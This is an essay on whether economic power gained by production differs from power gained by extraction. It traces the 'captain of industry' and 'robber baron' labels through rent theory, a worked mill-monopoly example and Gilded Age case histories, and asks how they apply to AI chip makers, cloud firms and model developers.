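# Captains of industry, robber barons and AI companies: can we tell productive from extractive economic power?

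## Where the two labels come from and what they would have to show about AI

"Captain of industry" and "robber baron" are nineteenth-century names for very rich business leaders. A captain of industry got rich in a way that also benefited the country, for example by raising productivity. A robber baron, critics say, got rich through political favour, exclusion of rivals or exploitation. Historians and journalists have used both names for the Americans who built up the period's shipping lines, railways, steel mills and oil refineries, and often for the same people, such as Cornelius Vanderbilt, Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller. Commentators now call the heads of technology companies robber barons too, including some whose companies make artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute over the two names was about whether economic power gained by producing more differs from economic power gained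 by taking from others. If it does, the difference might help people judge the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Carlyle's captains

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle coined "captain of industry" and first used it for the aristocracy. Their job was to find work for everyone else, but in his 1833 essay "Count Cagliostro" he thought these "old Captains of Industry" were dwindling into "Captains of Idleness". Ten years later, in the book *Past and Present*, he gave the title to the mill-owners. His chapter "Captains of Industry" is an appeal to them, with very little praise. Carlyle told them that they were only half alive, that their banknotes were worth no more than a warrior's collection of scalps, and that without some nobleness they would remain "a mere gold-plated Doggery".

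Carlyle wanted employers to change how they treated their workers. He argued that no regiment would fight if the general could discharge his men on the evening of the battle and they could discharge him on the morning of it. Soldiers had pensions, promotions and a lasting covenant, while mill hands had a day's wages. He therefore asked employers to form permanent bonds with their workers and give them a "just share of conquest". He also hoped that English inventors would think less about cheaper goods and more about "fairer distribution of the produce at its present cheapness". By that standard, a manufacturer who only made cotton cheaper was not yet a captain of industry.

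Later users of the term dropped the condition. A captain of industry now usually means someone whose fortune came with higher productivity, larger markets, more jobs or big gifts to charity, however unevenly the gains were shared. That omission matters a great deal for any technology that might raise output while lowering wages. Carlyle's model of a good employer was the feudal baron, who lived among men loyal enough to die for him, yet within a generation American critics had made the baron their villain.

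### Barons on the Rhine and in New York

The first robber barons were medieval German lords who took illegal tolls from traffic on the Rhine, according to legend by stretching iron chains across the river. The comparison entered American journalism on 9 February 1859, when Henry J. Raymond, the editor of the *New York Times*, likened Vanderbilt to them in an editorial titled "Your money or your line". Vanderbilt, then a steamship owner, had undercut other companies and was taking a large monthly payment from one of them, the Pacific Mail Steamship Company, to stay out of the California trade. Raymond never wrote the words "robber baron", as Richard Bluttal notes in a popular account of these men. He accused Vanderbilt of "competition for competition's sake", which he said crowded out legitimate enterprises. The historian Richard R. John (2012), in *Robber Barons Redux*, finds this ironic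 because the practices Raymond attacked worked mostly against monopoly.

Reference works often date the phrase "robber barons" to the *Atlantic Monthly* of August 1870, where a writer judged the robber barons of the Middle Ages more honest than "this new aristocracy of swindling millionaires". John cites an earlier use, in a letter of January 1869 from the railway analyst Charles Francis Adams Jr. Adams wrote that, compared with Vanderbilt and the financiers Daniel Drew and Jay Gould, "the old robber barons were children in the art of thieving". In 1873 Adams's cousin Josiah Quincy used the phrase to attack stock watering, which meant inflating a railway's capital on paper and then charging shippers enough to pay dividends on all of it. Quincy said the medieval barons took a toll from whoever passed but never thought of making a whole community pay interest forever on what they had stolen.

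Cartoonists spread the idea. In June 1882 Bernhard Gillam drew "Our Robber Barons" for the satirical weekly *Puck*, showing Gould and Vanderbilt's son William ambushing a taxpayer. The "taxes" were the fees their companies charged for carrying goods, people and messages. The steps up to their "Castle Monopoly" bear the words "lobbyism", "friendly judges" and "land grants".

These critics objected to the manipulation of politics for private gain, and to owners who answered to nobody for how they used their position. John argues that they did not oppose big companies as such, and that they often complained that railway and telegraph companies were too small to do what the technology allowed. Most later versions of the argument have kept the objection to political manipulation but dropped the objection to unaccountable owners, the one that could still apply to a person who had earned every dollar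 honestly.

### From Josephson to Folsom

The journalist Matthew Josephson popularized the phrase "robber barons" with his history of the Gilded Age capitalists, which he wrote during the Great Depression. He later said he had taken it from an 1880 pamphlet by Kansas farmers. John shows that it came instead from well-connected families on the Atlantic coast.

Josephson's *The Robber Barons* (1934) is less harsh than its title suggests. He described conspiracies and plunder at length, but he also called his subjects the "new captains of industry" and credited them with replacing scattered, wasteful workshops with large-scale production. In a 1962 foreword he called them "agents of progress", a phrase he took from Karl Marx. On his account, the same businessmen did both good and harm, often in the same transaction, and the open question was how much progress and how much catastrophe had resulted.

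Defenders soon answered. In a 1940 biography of Rockefeller, Allan Nevins conceded that Rockefeller had used unethical and illegal methods but argued that he had brought order to a chaotic trade. Hal Bridges (1958), in *The Robber Baron Concept in American History*, called the dispute the "most vehement and persistent controversy in business history". John reports that Alfred Chandler, the dominant business historian of the following decades, dismissed it in 1984 as a debate over "vaguely defined moral issues" that was unlikely to yield any useful generalisation. This is a serious objection to reviving the two labels for AI or anything else. But John also points out that Chandler leaned towards Nevins's side, which suggests that refusing to discuss the question does not make someone neutral on it.

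Burton Folsom, an American historian and free-market advocate, tried to sharpen the distinction in the late 1980s. His book *Entrepreneurs vs. the State*, later reissued as *The Myth of the Robber Barons*, divides businessmen into market entrepreneurs, who succeed by offering a better or cheaper product, and political entrepreneurs, who succeed through government aid. John Chamberlain's review, *A Reviewers Notebook* (1988), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, retells Folsom's best pair of examples. James J. Hill built the Great Northern Railroad to the Pacific slowly and without subsidy, developing farms along the line so that the railroad would have something to carry. Henry Villard received government aid, built hotels and health spas in the wilderness, and went broke.

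Folsom's division is closer to the *Puck* cartoon than the title of his book suggests. According to a review in Chronicles, the historian Forrest McDonald's introduction to the book likened political entrepreneurs to the medieval robber barons, because both got their wealth through coercive power. Folsom condemns lobbying, friendly judges and land grants. He disagrees with the cartoonists mainly about who was guilty, and the elder Vanderbilt is one of his heroes.

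In a passage quoted in Starrett's blog post *Stanford v. Vanderbilt*, McDonald wrote that the products of political entrepreneurs were "invariably" worse and more expensive than those of their market rivals. If that were true, an observer who knew only how someone got rich could predict how their products compared with their rivals' in quality and price. Folsom is more careful, conceding that no entrepreneur "fits perfectly into one category or the other," though he thinks most fall mainly into one.

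### Means and effects

American schools still teach the two names as a pair. EDSITEment's *The Industrial Age in America*, a lesson plan from the National Endowment for the Humanities, has pupils try to tell robber barons from captains of industry. But people usually call someone a captain of industry because of what the business did for the country, and a robber baron because of how the owner got the money, so an owner can fit both labels, only one, or neither.

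| | Good effects on others | Bad effects on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Market means (no government favour)** | Hill builds the Great Northern without subsidy and develops the land along it. | Vanderbilt takes a monthly payment to keep his ships off the California route, and travellers lose a competing line. |
| **Political means** | The Union Pacific and Central Pacific, with federal charters and subsidies, join up to carry trains across the West. | Villard builds in the Northwest with government aid, spends on resorts in the wilderness and goes broke. |

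Hill is a captain of industry whether he is judged by his means or by their effects. If Folsom is right about Villard, he is a robber baron on one of those tests and not a captain on the other. Neither label settles the case of the subsidised transcontinental railways or of Vanderbilt's payment, because judging by means leads to a different label than judging by effects. Anyone who still chooses one label is deciding, without saying so, which test matters more.

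The effects of the railway subsidies are also hard to judge. FEE's reviewer complains that historians have excused the subsidies on the ground that nobody could have crossed the continent without them, and Folsom answers that Hill did. They disagree about what would have happened without the subsidies, and inspecting the companies' conduct cannot settle that. Even people who dislike the phrase "robber baron" reach opposite verdicts on Gould. The reviewer in Chronicles puts him among those who milked the government and ran shoddy enterprises into the ground. A contributor to American Heritage magazine credits him with rescuing the Union Pacific and with doing more to develop the country west of the Mississippi than anyone except perhaps Hill.

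Vanderbilt's payment shows a gap in the other half of the table. It counts as "market means" only because he asked no government for a privilege, and few people would call it fair. Folsom's test detects only help from the state, so a private agreement not to compete passes it, as does a price-fixing pool of the kind Carnegie sometimes joined. Anyone who wants to judge a company by its means has to check separately whether it excluded rivals without the state's help.

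### Who earns money from AI

Companies make most current general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, by training them. A computer program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts its training data well. The data are text, images, computer code and recordings. Companies copy much of this material from the internet, license some of it, and pay people or use other models to produce the rest, so much of it is the work of authors who never dealt with the company. Training also takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Running the finished model for users takes additional compute.

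Four kinds of business earn money from AI. Chip makers sell the processors, the best known of which are designed by Nvidia and manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and charge for access, by subscription or by the amount of text a customer sends and receives. Other firms build products on those models, such as tools for lawyers or programmers, and pay the developer each time a customer uses one.

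Much of the money therefore goes from the user through the product firm and the developer to the cloud company and the chip maker. Some companies collect at several points. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and puts them into its own search engine. The big cloud companies also own stakes in developers that are their customers. How a company gets rich can differ from stage to stage. A chip maker with high profits may have the best chip, or it may control a point that everyone else must pass through, as the lords on the Rhine did. Economists would want to know how much of the profit is rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use.

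Commentators who revive the insult "robber baron" seldom make these distinctions. President Joe Biden used it in his January 2025 farewell address when he warned about concentrated wealth and power. A year later, Jane Hoffman's opinion piece for the *Boston Globe*, *The Robber Barons Are Back. Here's What We Should Do About It* (2026), applied it to seven men: the heads of Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Hoffman noted that their companies made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

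Chip makers and cloud companies are well represented on that list. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent, but the list includes Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who is there for Tesla but also founded the AI developer xAI. Hoffman defines robber barons by how they got rich, as people who exploited the system for personal gain, but argues largely from the size of the seven companies, the political influence of the very rich and the growing wealth gap. None of this evidence shows how any of the seven fortunes was made. Like Josephson, Hoffman grants that the same men have made life much better as well as much worse.

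McDonald's prediction about political and market entrepreneurs, applied to AI, implies that we can tell from how an AI company gained its wealth whether its power is harmful. For that to hold, outsiders must be able to find out how the company got its money, and the link between means and effects must have been reliable in the past, with few exceptions like the subsidised railways or Vanderbilt's payment. The link must also extend to a kind of power that railways and refineries did not have. An AI developer owns a business, and it also controls a capability, which is what its system enables the holder to do, as distinct from the money the system earns. Suppose a developer won every customer with a better and cheaper model and never asked a government for anything. Folsom would have to class its founder with Hill, even if the developer's system could break into computer networks or do the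 jobs of most of its customers' employees.

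## What economic theory counts as productive and as extractive

Economists distinguish productive from extractive income by asking where it comes from and whether everyone else would be better or worse off if it stopped. Much of their answer rests on economic rent. Econlib's biography *Gordon Tullock* defines rent from the seller's side as what producers receive minus the least they would have accepted. The buyer's equivalent, consumer surplus, is what buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Earning rent isn't wrong in itself. If a singer would perform for a tenth of her fee, the rest is rent, yet her audience may still think the tickets are cheap. To judge a fortune made of rent, one has to know how the rent arose and how long it would last if the owner did nothing to protect it.

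### A miller with a better mill

In a hypothetical district, households pay millers to grind their grain. At a price of P pence a load they buy Q loads a year, where P = 100 − Q. Grinding a load by hand costs 60 pence, including an ordinary living for the miller. Many hand millers compete, so the price is 60, households buy 40 loads, and no miller earns any rent. Households would have paid between 60 and nearly 100 pence for each of those loads but pay only 60, so they gain a consumer surplus of half of 40 × 40, or 800 pence a year.

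A woman now builds a water mill that can grind a load at a cost of 40. With no competitors she would charge 70, but the hand millers would win back the trade if she charged more than 60. So she charges just under 60, grinds all 40 loads and earns about 20 on each, or 800 a year. This is innovation profit, the temporary gain of a firm that does something better or cheaper before others copy it. Households pay almost the same price as before, so nearly all the gain from the water mill goes to her. The hand millers have lost their trade, and this calculation leaves out their loss, on the large assumption that they can earn as good a living elsewhere.

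Then her rivals build water mills too. Competition pushes the price down to 40 and her profit disappears. Households now buy 60 loads, and their surplus rises from 800 to 1,800. In this example, buyers get almost nothing from the invention until her rivals copy it.

But without the prospect of earning that 800, she might never have built the mill. If the design had cost her 2,000 to work out, a one-year lead would not have covered the cost, but a three-year lead would have. Part of an innovator's profit is needed to make the innovation worth attempting. Only the excess over its full cost is rent in the long run, and a single year's accounts cannot show how much that is.

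Some profits last even when copying is legal. Suppose the district has only one stream fast enough to turn a wheel. Others know how a water mill works but have nowhere to build one, so the mill's owner keeps collecting 800 a year long after she last did anything new. Economists would call most of that a scarcity rent on the stream. Burton Folsom would still have to call her a market entrepreneur, since she asked no government for anything.

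A firm can also use its position to take money that another firm needs to recover its investment. The Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a chapter from a Canadian free-market think tank, describes oil producers who drill wells along the only pipeline to a group of refineries. Once the wells are drilled, they cannot be moved, so the pipeline's owner can push down the price of the crude until it covers the cost of pumping but not of drilling. The producers' income above their running costs is called a quasi-rent. They need it to repay the cost of drilling, but they will keep pumping without it. Producers who foresee this problem insist on long contracts, invest less, or merge with the pipeline's owner.

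### A monopoly granted by law

In the example with hand mills, the lord of the district could give one miller the sole right to grind. The miller's cost is still 60 a load. His profit is highest at a price of 80, when households buy 20 loads and he earns 400. This is monopoly profit, which a seller earns by holding the price above cost when nobody else can or may sell. The households' surplus falls from 800 to 200. Of the 600 they lose, 400 goes to the monopolist. The other 200 goes to nobody and is called the deadweight loss. It arises because households no longer buy 20 loads that were worth more to them than the cost of grinding.

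Economists long treated the deadweight loss as the whole social cost of monopoly. They ignored the 400 transferred from buyers to the monopolist because one person's loss was another's gain. By that measure, monopoly hardly mattered. Econlib reports that Arnold Harberger put the loss at about 0.1 per cent of gross national product for the United States in the 1950s. In a table of such studies that Tullock later reproduced, most of the estimates for monopolies and tariffs are well under 1 per cent. Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, first published in 1967, opens with the embarrassment these small estimates caused. Robert Mundell had warned in 1962 that unless theorists re-examined their tools, someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

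Tullock's answer was that people use up resources competing for the 400. Theft is also a transfer, but thieves spend time and tools on it and householders buy locks, and those resources could have been used to produce something. People will likewise spend money to obtain a monopoly worth 400 a year. If five hand millers each spend 80 on lawyers and journeys to court, they use up the entire 400, and the district loses 600 instead of 200.

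Anne Krueger coined the term rent-seeking for spending effort to get a larger share of existing wealth without creating any more. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes how people in developing countries competed for import licences, both legally and illegally. When officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they would never use, and when officials divided them among applicants, too many small importers set up in business. Others moved their offices to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. In her view, even bribes used up resources rather than just transferring money, because the hope of receiving them led people to spend years studying for government jobs.

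Krueger's model gives a way to measure the waste. People leave farming to chase licences until the average income from trading and licence-chasing falls to the farm wage. The total rent from the licences then equals the farm wage multiplied by the number of people chasing them, so it measures the value of the work the economy loses. Krueger estimated rents of all kinds at 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of Turkey's national product in 1968. She called the figures rough, and they measure waste only if people compete for the full value of the rents. If one man holds the licence by birth and nobody can challenge him, he collects the rent and the economy wastes much less. Krueger accepted the awkward conclusion that giving all the licences to a single importer would usually leave a country richer than letting many compete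 for them, though perhaps less fair.

She also observed that firms do not specialise in rent-seeking and that most people who do it do not think they are doing it. Because rent-seeking is one part of an ordinary business, it is hard to sort whole companies, or whole people, into productive and extractive groups.

### When the innovator bans copying

The water miller can also do both, first making her fortune productively and then maintaining it by extraction. At the end of her first good year, she persuades the lord to permanently forbid anyone else from building a water mill. She continues to charge just under 60 and earn 800. Without the ban, households' surplus would soon have risen to 1,800 a year, but it stays at 800. Of the 1,000 they forgo each year, 800 goes to her and 200 is deadweight loss.

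She might ask for more and have the hand mills closed too. With no competitors left, she charges 70, grinds 30 loads and earns 900. Households now have a surplus of 450, which is less than they had before anyone invented the water mill.

| Situation | Price | Loads a year | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand mills compete | 60 | 40 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Water miller ahead of her rivals | just under 60 | 40 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
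| Rivals have copied her | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| One hand miller with a legal monopoly | 80 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Water miller, copying banned | just under 60 | 40 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Water miller, copying and hand mills banned | 70 | 30 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |

The water miller's prices, profits and sales are the same whether she is ahead of her rivals or protected by the ban. An inspector who saw only those figures could not tell the two cases apart. He would have to know what her rivals would have done without the ban. Even in her worst case, the total is well above the earlier 800, so she could truthfully say that her mill has made the district richer.

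A short ban is easier to defend. If the mill cost 2,000 to design and rivals could copy it within a week, three years of protection might be the only way to get it built. Once the inventor has recovered the cost, further protection no longer helps pay for the invention. English law made roughly this distinction in 1624, when the Statute of Monopolies abolished most royal grants of monopoly but let inventors keep exclusive rights for up to fourteen years. Economists still argue about how long protection should last, and the theory of rent doesn't settle the question.

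### Baumol and the rules of the game

In the twelfth century, the owner of a water mill won a court ban on nearby mills driven by animals or people. The Cistercian monks, who built and improved water mills across Europe, also asked the courts to stop their neighbours from using animal-powered ones. The American economist William Baumol describes both cases. In *Entrepreneurship*, Baumol (1990) asked why some societies get so much more out of their enterprising people than others do. The usual explanation was that the spirit of enterprise had weakened in some societies and grown in others. He called this "a counsel of despair", since no government knows how to revive a spirit.

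Baumol defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious and creative in finding ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige, a definition that doesn't require them to care whether they also add to production. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter had listed the forms innovation can take, including new goods, new methods, new markets and the creation of a monopoly. Baumol extended the list to innovations in rent-seeking, such as a legal manoeuvre that nobody had tried before. If enterprising people can use their talents for production or for rent-seeking, they will tend to choose whichever brings more pay and prestige, and that depends on the "rules of the game".

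Baumol argued that entrepreneurs' contribution to production varies between societies much more than their number does, because they divide their efforts differently. He proposed that the rules differ greatly between times and places, that entrepreneurs' behaviour changes with the rules, and that this change can strongly affect how much an economy innovates. *Rent Seeking in India* had argued similarly in 1988 that enterprising people will rationally attend to politics where alertness to politics is better rewarded than alertness to markets.

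If Baumol is right, whether someone becomes a "captain" or a "robber baron" depends on the rules as much as on the person. James J. Hill, who built his railway without subsidy, might have become a courtier in a country where only courtiers got rich. Or he might have stayed poor while a better flatterer got rich instead. Baumol allowed for both possibilities. In either case, we can infer a good deal from a rich person's conduct about what the rules rewarded, but less about what that person would do under other rules.

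His evidence comes from history. Respectable Romans could get rich from land, moneylending and public office, and left trade largely to freed slaves. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of the time, came home from his province with 2.2 million sesterces in lawful profit, more than three times what he thought a year of luxury would cost. The Romans had the water mill from the first century BC but made little use of it for about three hundred years, and their engineers in Alexandria had a steam engine that opened a temple's doors. In imperial China, the best rewards went to men who passed examinations in subjects like Confucian philosophy and calligraphy, and officials could confiscate or take over a successful business. Chinese inventors produced paper and gunpowder, but some historians think industry did not flourish afterwards.

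In early medieval Europe, barons got rich by taking each other's land and castles. Baumol counted their innovations, including stone castles, better armour and new cavalry tactics, as military entrepreneurship. So an innovation can be brilliant and still add nothing to a country's output. From the eleventh century, the church and kings restrained private war, and towns won protection against arbitrary taxes. Water mills spread in the same period, until 68 stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. In the fourteenth century the Hundred Years' War made soldiering profitable again, and industry slowed.

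These cases establish the first proposition well enough, since the rewards open to an ambitious Roman and an ambitious Parisian miller plainly differed. They give weaker support to the second, which Baumol himself said they "hardly" prove. For the third he had only a correlation, and nothing like a controlled experiment. He relied entirely on historians' work, some of it disputed. Other causes may also have mattered, since the plague struck in the fourteenth century and some historians blame slavery for Rome's neglect of the water mill. Baumol replied that slaves cost money to feed, so an owner who wanted to be rich should still have preferred the mill. The argument also risks circularity, because we infer what a distant society's rules rewarded partly from what its ambitious people did.

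Baumol's best case also shows that the rules are hard to divide neatly into good and bad. He thought that medieval owners may have built water mills to get the local monopoly that came with them, not to gain efficiency. If so, the same rule rewarded both the invention and the exclusion of rivals. Henrekson and Stenkula (2021), in *William J. Baumol*, report that he is now best known for distinguishing productive, unproductive and destructive entrepreneurship, but building a mill could be productive and unproductive at once.

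### How much innovators keep

The mill example does not show how long real innovators stay ahead, and therefore how much of the gain they keep. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. People who defend large fortunes often cite this figure. *The returns from innovation* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the economist Don Boudreaux's interpretation that society pays "a paltry $2.20" for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation.

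Nordhaus used a model much like the mill example, in which an innovation cuts costs and the innovator at first keeps some of the saving as profit, but that share shrinks as rivals catch up. He then compared productivity with profits across American business from 1948 to 2001, rather than adding up what individual inventors earned. If innovators had kept most of the savings, profits should have risen with productivity, but prices mostly fell with costs. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at the start and judged that this share fell by about 20 per cent a year, which comes to 2.2 per cent over the life of an innovation.

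In the mill district, the water miller keeps the whole gain for the first year only. After that, households are 1,000 a year better off than they were with hand mills. Ignoring interest, her share of the total gain falls to about 2.2 per cent after 36 years of copied mills. But if she wins her ban in the first year, she keeps nearly all of the gain for as long as the ban lasts. A low average like Nordhaus's therefore depends on copying, and a company that can prevent copying cannot cite it in its defence.

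The estimate has other limits. It averages over a whole economy and half a century, combining a great many innovators who kept almost nothing with a few who kept a lot, so it does not show which of them a particular billionaire resembles. It counts only profit above the normal return on capital, which is much less than what buyers paid, and it depends on what Nordhaus took that normal return to be. It compares the world with an innovation to the world without it, although somebody else might have made the same discovery a year later. It also leaves out losses to people such as the hand millers.

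### Big because efficient, or protected because big

A water miller who undersells everyone ends up with the whole market. In the mid-twentieth century, many economists would have found that suspicious in itself, because they had noticed that industries with a few large firms earned higher profits and concluded that those firms had stopped competing on price. According to the Fraser Institute, Harold Demsetz of the University of California, Los Angeles, began to doubt this after hearing someone at a Chicago club remark that General Motors was the only carmaker making money. If carmakers had been keeping prices high by not competing, the smaller ones should have made money too.

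Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, found that large firms had lower costs than small ones in concentrated industries but not in unconcentrated ones. He concluded that firms often grow large because they are efficient, and that their efficiency also explains their profits. Peltzman (1977) later compared how concentration was related to prices and to costs. In his data, concentration was associated with somewhat higher prices, but much more strongly with lower costs. He saw "a clear dilemma for antitrust policy", because a government that stops efficient firms from growing may waste resources without helping consumers.

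The mill figures partly support Demsetz. The water miller before her ban and the hand miller with his legal monopoly each have the whole market. She looks worse because she earns 800 to his 400 and charges 50 percent above her costs, while he charges only a third above his. Yet he has harmed every buyer, while she has harmed none. High profits and a large market share cannot distinguish the two cases, but comparing each miller's price with the old price of 60 can.

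However, low costs are weaker evidence of efficiency than Demsetz's admirers suppose. A pipeline owner who forces down the price of crude also lowers his costs, but he does it by taking money from the drillers. We can call a firm efficient only if we know that it uses less labour and material, rather than just paying less for them.

The same caution applies to measures of concentration in AI. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a single seller. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a score of about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each of our millers would also score 10,000. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, and that the reason for a rise has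 to be found market by market.

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Luigi Zingales (2017), an economist at the University of Chicago, accepts temporary market power that comes from innovation, which he thinks drives much of progress. He worries that large firms will enter a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Market power makes a firm more able to influence politicians, partly because a company that will clearly still exist in ten years can credibly hint at a job later. It also gives the firm more to fear from politicians, who might take its profits away. Firms that owe their position to luck or to arriving first have the most to fear, because a government could seize their profits without discouraging much useful work.

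A permanent ban on copying is worth up to 800 a year to the water miller, twice what the hand miller would pay for his monopoly, and one good year gives her the money to pay for it. The better the invention, the more its owner can gain by protecting it. Households would lose 1,000 a year, more than she stands to gain, but if there are a thousand of them, each loses only a penny, too little to justify a trip to court. Zingales makes the same point about modern lobbying, where companies often win cheaply because the public is badly organised. He says of the great industrialists of the Gilded Age that "they were both titans and robber barons", because a larger prize creates a greater temptation to cheat.

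Another of Zingales's examples is the East India Company, which got a fifteen-year monopoly of England's eastern trade in 1600. The company kept some part of that monopoly until 1833 by lending to the Treasury, bribing politicians and buying into a rival until the rival had to merge with it. The modern evidence is weaker. Zingales cites a study in which regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, but those banks may differ from others in other ways. Google spent only $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenue was about $80 billion. Zingales replies that a Mafia boss does not pay large bribes either, because people already know what he can do to them. That may be so, but if both high and low spending count as signs of power, spending can't show which companies have it. His better suggestion is to look at what companies get from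 governments rather than what they pay.

He also relies on figures showing that more than three quarters of American industries grew more concentrated in the two decades before he wrote. Akimitsu cites later work that defined markets more narrowly, as an antitrust court would, and found that concentration in the typical market fell slightly between 1994 and 2019.

Demsetz and Zingales disagree less than they seem to. Demsetz thought economists should pay "virtually no attention" to barriers to entry that did not come from government, and Zingales expects successful firms to buy the barriers that do. A firm can be large because it is efficient in one decade and because the law protects it in the next, and we cannot tell which from its size. Two questions remain in dispute: how often efficient firms go on to buy protection, and whether a firm can shut out rivals for long without it. Zingales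 thinks the answer to the first varies by country, depending on such things as campaign finance law, independent courts and newspapers that big business does not own. He also gives a reason to be somewhat less optimistic than Baumol, who thought it easier to change the rules than to change people: those who have done best under the old rules have the most money to spend on keeping them.

Governments that step in to break the circle may start another. Krueger feared that voters who see wealth as a reward for influence will demand more regulation. This would create more licences and favours to compete for, confirming the voters' suspicions. AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooked the chance that governments will end up controlling corporations. That is a little unfair, since he describes regimes such as Suharto's Indonesia, where rulers handed out monopolies,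 and warns that a state can be too strong as well as too weak. But the objection does apply to the mill example, where the lord has so far only handed out favours. He may also see that the water mill earns 800 a year and decide to take it for himself.

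## Case histories of American shipping, railways, oil and steel

Cornelius Vanderbilt, James J. Hill, John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie supply most of the examples on both sides of the argument about robber barons. Historians drew the categories from careers like theirs, so if the way people make their money predicts what they do to everyone else, it should do so for these four.

### Vanderbilt's steamships

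Vanderbilt began by helping to break a monopoly. The New York legislature had given Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton the sole right to run steamboats in the state's waters, and Aaron Ogden held a licence from them for the crossing to New Jersey. Thomas Gibbons ran a cheaper boat without one and hired Vanderbilt, then 23, to manage the business. David Henderson's defence of the robber barons, published by Econlib, rightly emphasises this. In 1824 the Supreme Court ruled for Gibbons, and Burton Folsom reports that the fare from New York City to Albany soon fell from seven dollars to three. Vanderbilt's methods and their effects were both good, although ending the monopoly took a court ruling as well as a low fare.

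Vanderbilt later competed with a subsidised line in the Atlantic. Congress paid Edward Collins $385,000 a year, raised to $858,000 in 1852, to run mail steamers between New York and Liverpool. Vanderbilt offered to carry the mail for about half as much. Congress refused, so in 1855 he put his own ships on the route without a subsidy. Congress then withdrew the increase, and Collins's line closed in 1858. Folsom presents this as a victory for the market entrepreneur. But Collins had also lost two ships. The *Arctic* sank in 1854, killing some 300 people, and the *Pacific* disappeared in 1856. Without those losses, the subsidised line might have lasted longer.

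Rivals also paid Vanderbilt to stop competing. In 1834 a group of Hudson River operators gave him $100,000, and promised $5,000 a year, to keep his boats off the river for ten years. The payments from the California lines, which had annoyed the *New York Times*, reached $56,000 a month. Fares stayed low only until his competitors agreed to pay him. The California lines held federal mail contracts, and Folsom estimates that they gave Vanderbilt about three quarters of their subsidy. Much of the money was therefore public, although he had asked Congress for nothing. Anyone who classifies fortunes by how they were made has to decide whether government aid counts when it comes through a competitor.

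In 1868, when Vanderbilt, then 73, tried to buy control of the Erie Railway, he and his opponents both obtained court orders from friendly judges. He had fought a monopoly granted by law when he was 23, and accepted payment to stop competing when he was 40. A single label for his whole career would hide these differences.

### The Union Pacific and the Great Northern

Congress chose two companies to build the first railway to the Pacific. The Union Pacific built westward from Nebraska and the Central Pacific eastward from California. Under Acts of 1862 and 1864, the government lent them $16,000 to $48,000 in bonds per mile, depending on the terrain, and gave them blocks of land beside the track. Because the aid came by the mile, the companies could earn it by laying track that few people would use.

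The Union Pacific's promoters profited from building the railway. They owned a construction firm called Crédit Mobilier, and as directors of the railway they hired it at inflated prices. They took their profit at once and left the railway's other investors and its creditors, including the government, with a company deep in debt. Estimates of the profit range from about $13 million to more than $20 million. Oakes Ames, a congressman and one of the promoters, sold shares in the firm to other congressmen for less than they were worth. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, and the House of Representatives censured Ames the next year.

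The historian Richard White thinks the Pacific railways had a more basic problem than theft. He told Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, that experienced railway managers in the East had calculated that the lines could never pay for themselves, because there was too little to carry. The companies borrowed in Europe, often receiving only $75 or $80 for a bond on which they owed $100. They pledged their track, equipment, granted land and eventually their future profits. Settlers in Utah and Nevada could produce little for sale, while those farther east grew so much that crops glutted the market. White blames railway debt for much of the damage in the crashes of 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s. The Pacific lines were supposed to make freight cheaper than the route through Panama, but he says they ended up buying a competing steamship company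 to raise its rates. If he is right, the subsidies enriched the wrong people and also got the lines built too early and in the wrong places.

Folsom answers with the example of Hill. *The Myth of the Robber Barons*, a summary by the Atlas Society, which promotes Ayn Rand's philosophy, contrasts Hill's unsubsidised Great Northern with rivals that took land, subsidies and tax breaks and still ended in scandal and bankruptcy. The contrast is real, since the Great Northern survived the panic of 1893, which bankrupted both the Union Pacific and Henry Villard's old line, the Northern Pacific.

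But Hill's system also began with granted land. In the late 1870s he and his partners bought a bankrupt Minnesota railway, the St Paul and Pacific, whose land grant would total more than two million acres if they finished the line in time. They did, and selling the land helped pay for their early growth. Hill later extended the railway across the mountains without a subsidy, as Folsom says, but we can't tell from this whether someone without public land could have done the same.

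The difference in timing also makes the comparison less reliable. The Union Pacific met the Central Pacific in 1869, while Hill's line reached the coast in 1893, when many more people lived in the West. A railway needs less subsidy if its customers are already there. White's complaint that the early lines were built too soon therefore supports Folsom's low opinion of the Union Pacific, but it also weakens Folsom's claim that Hill's success shows what an unsubsidised builder could have done in the 1860s.

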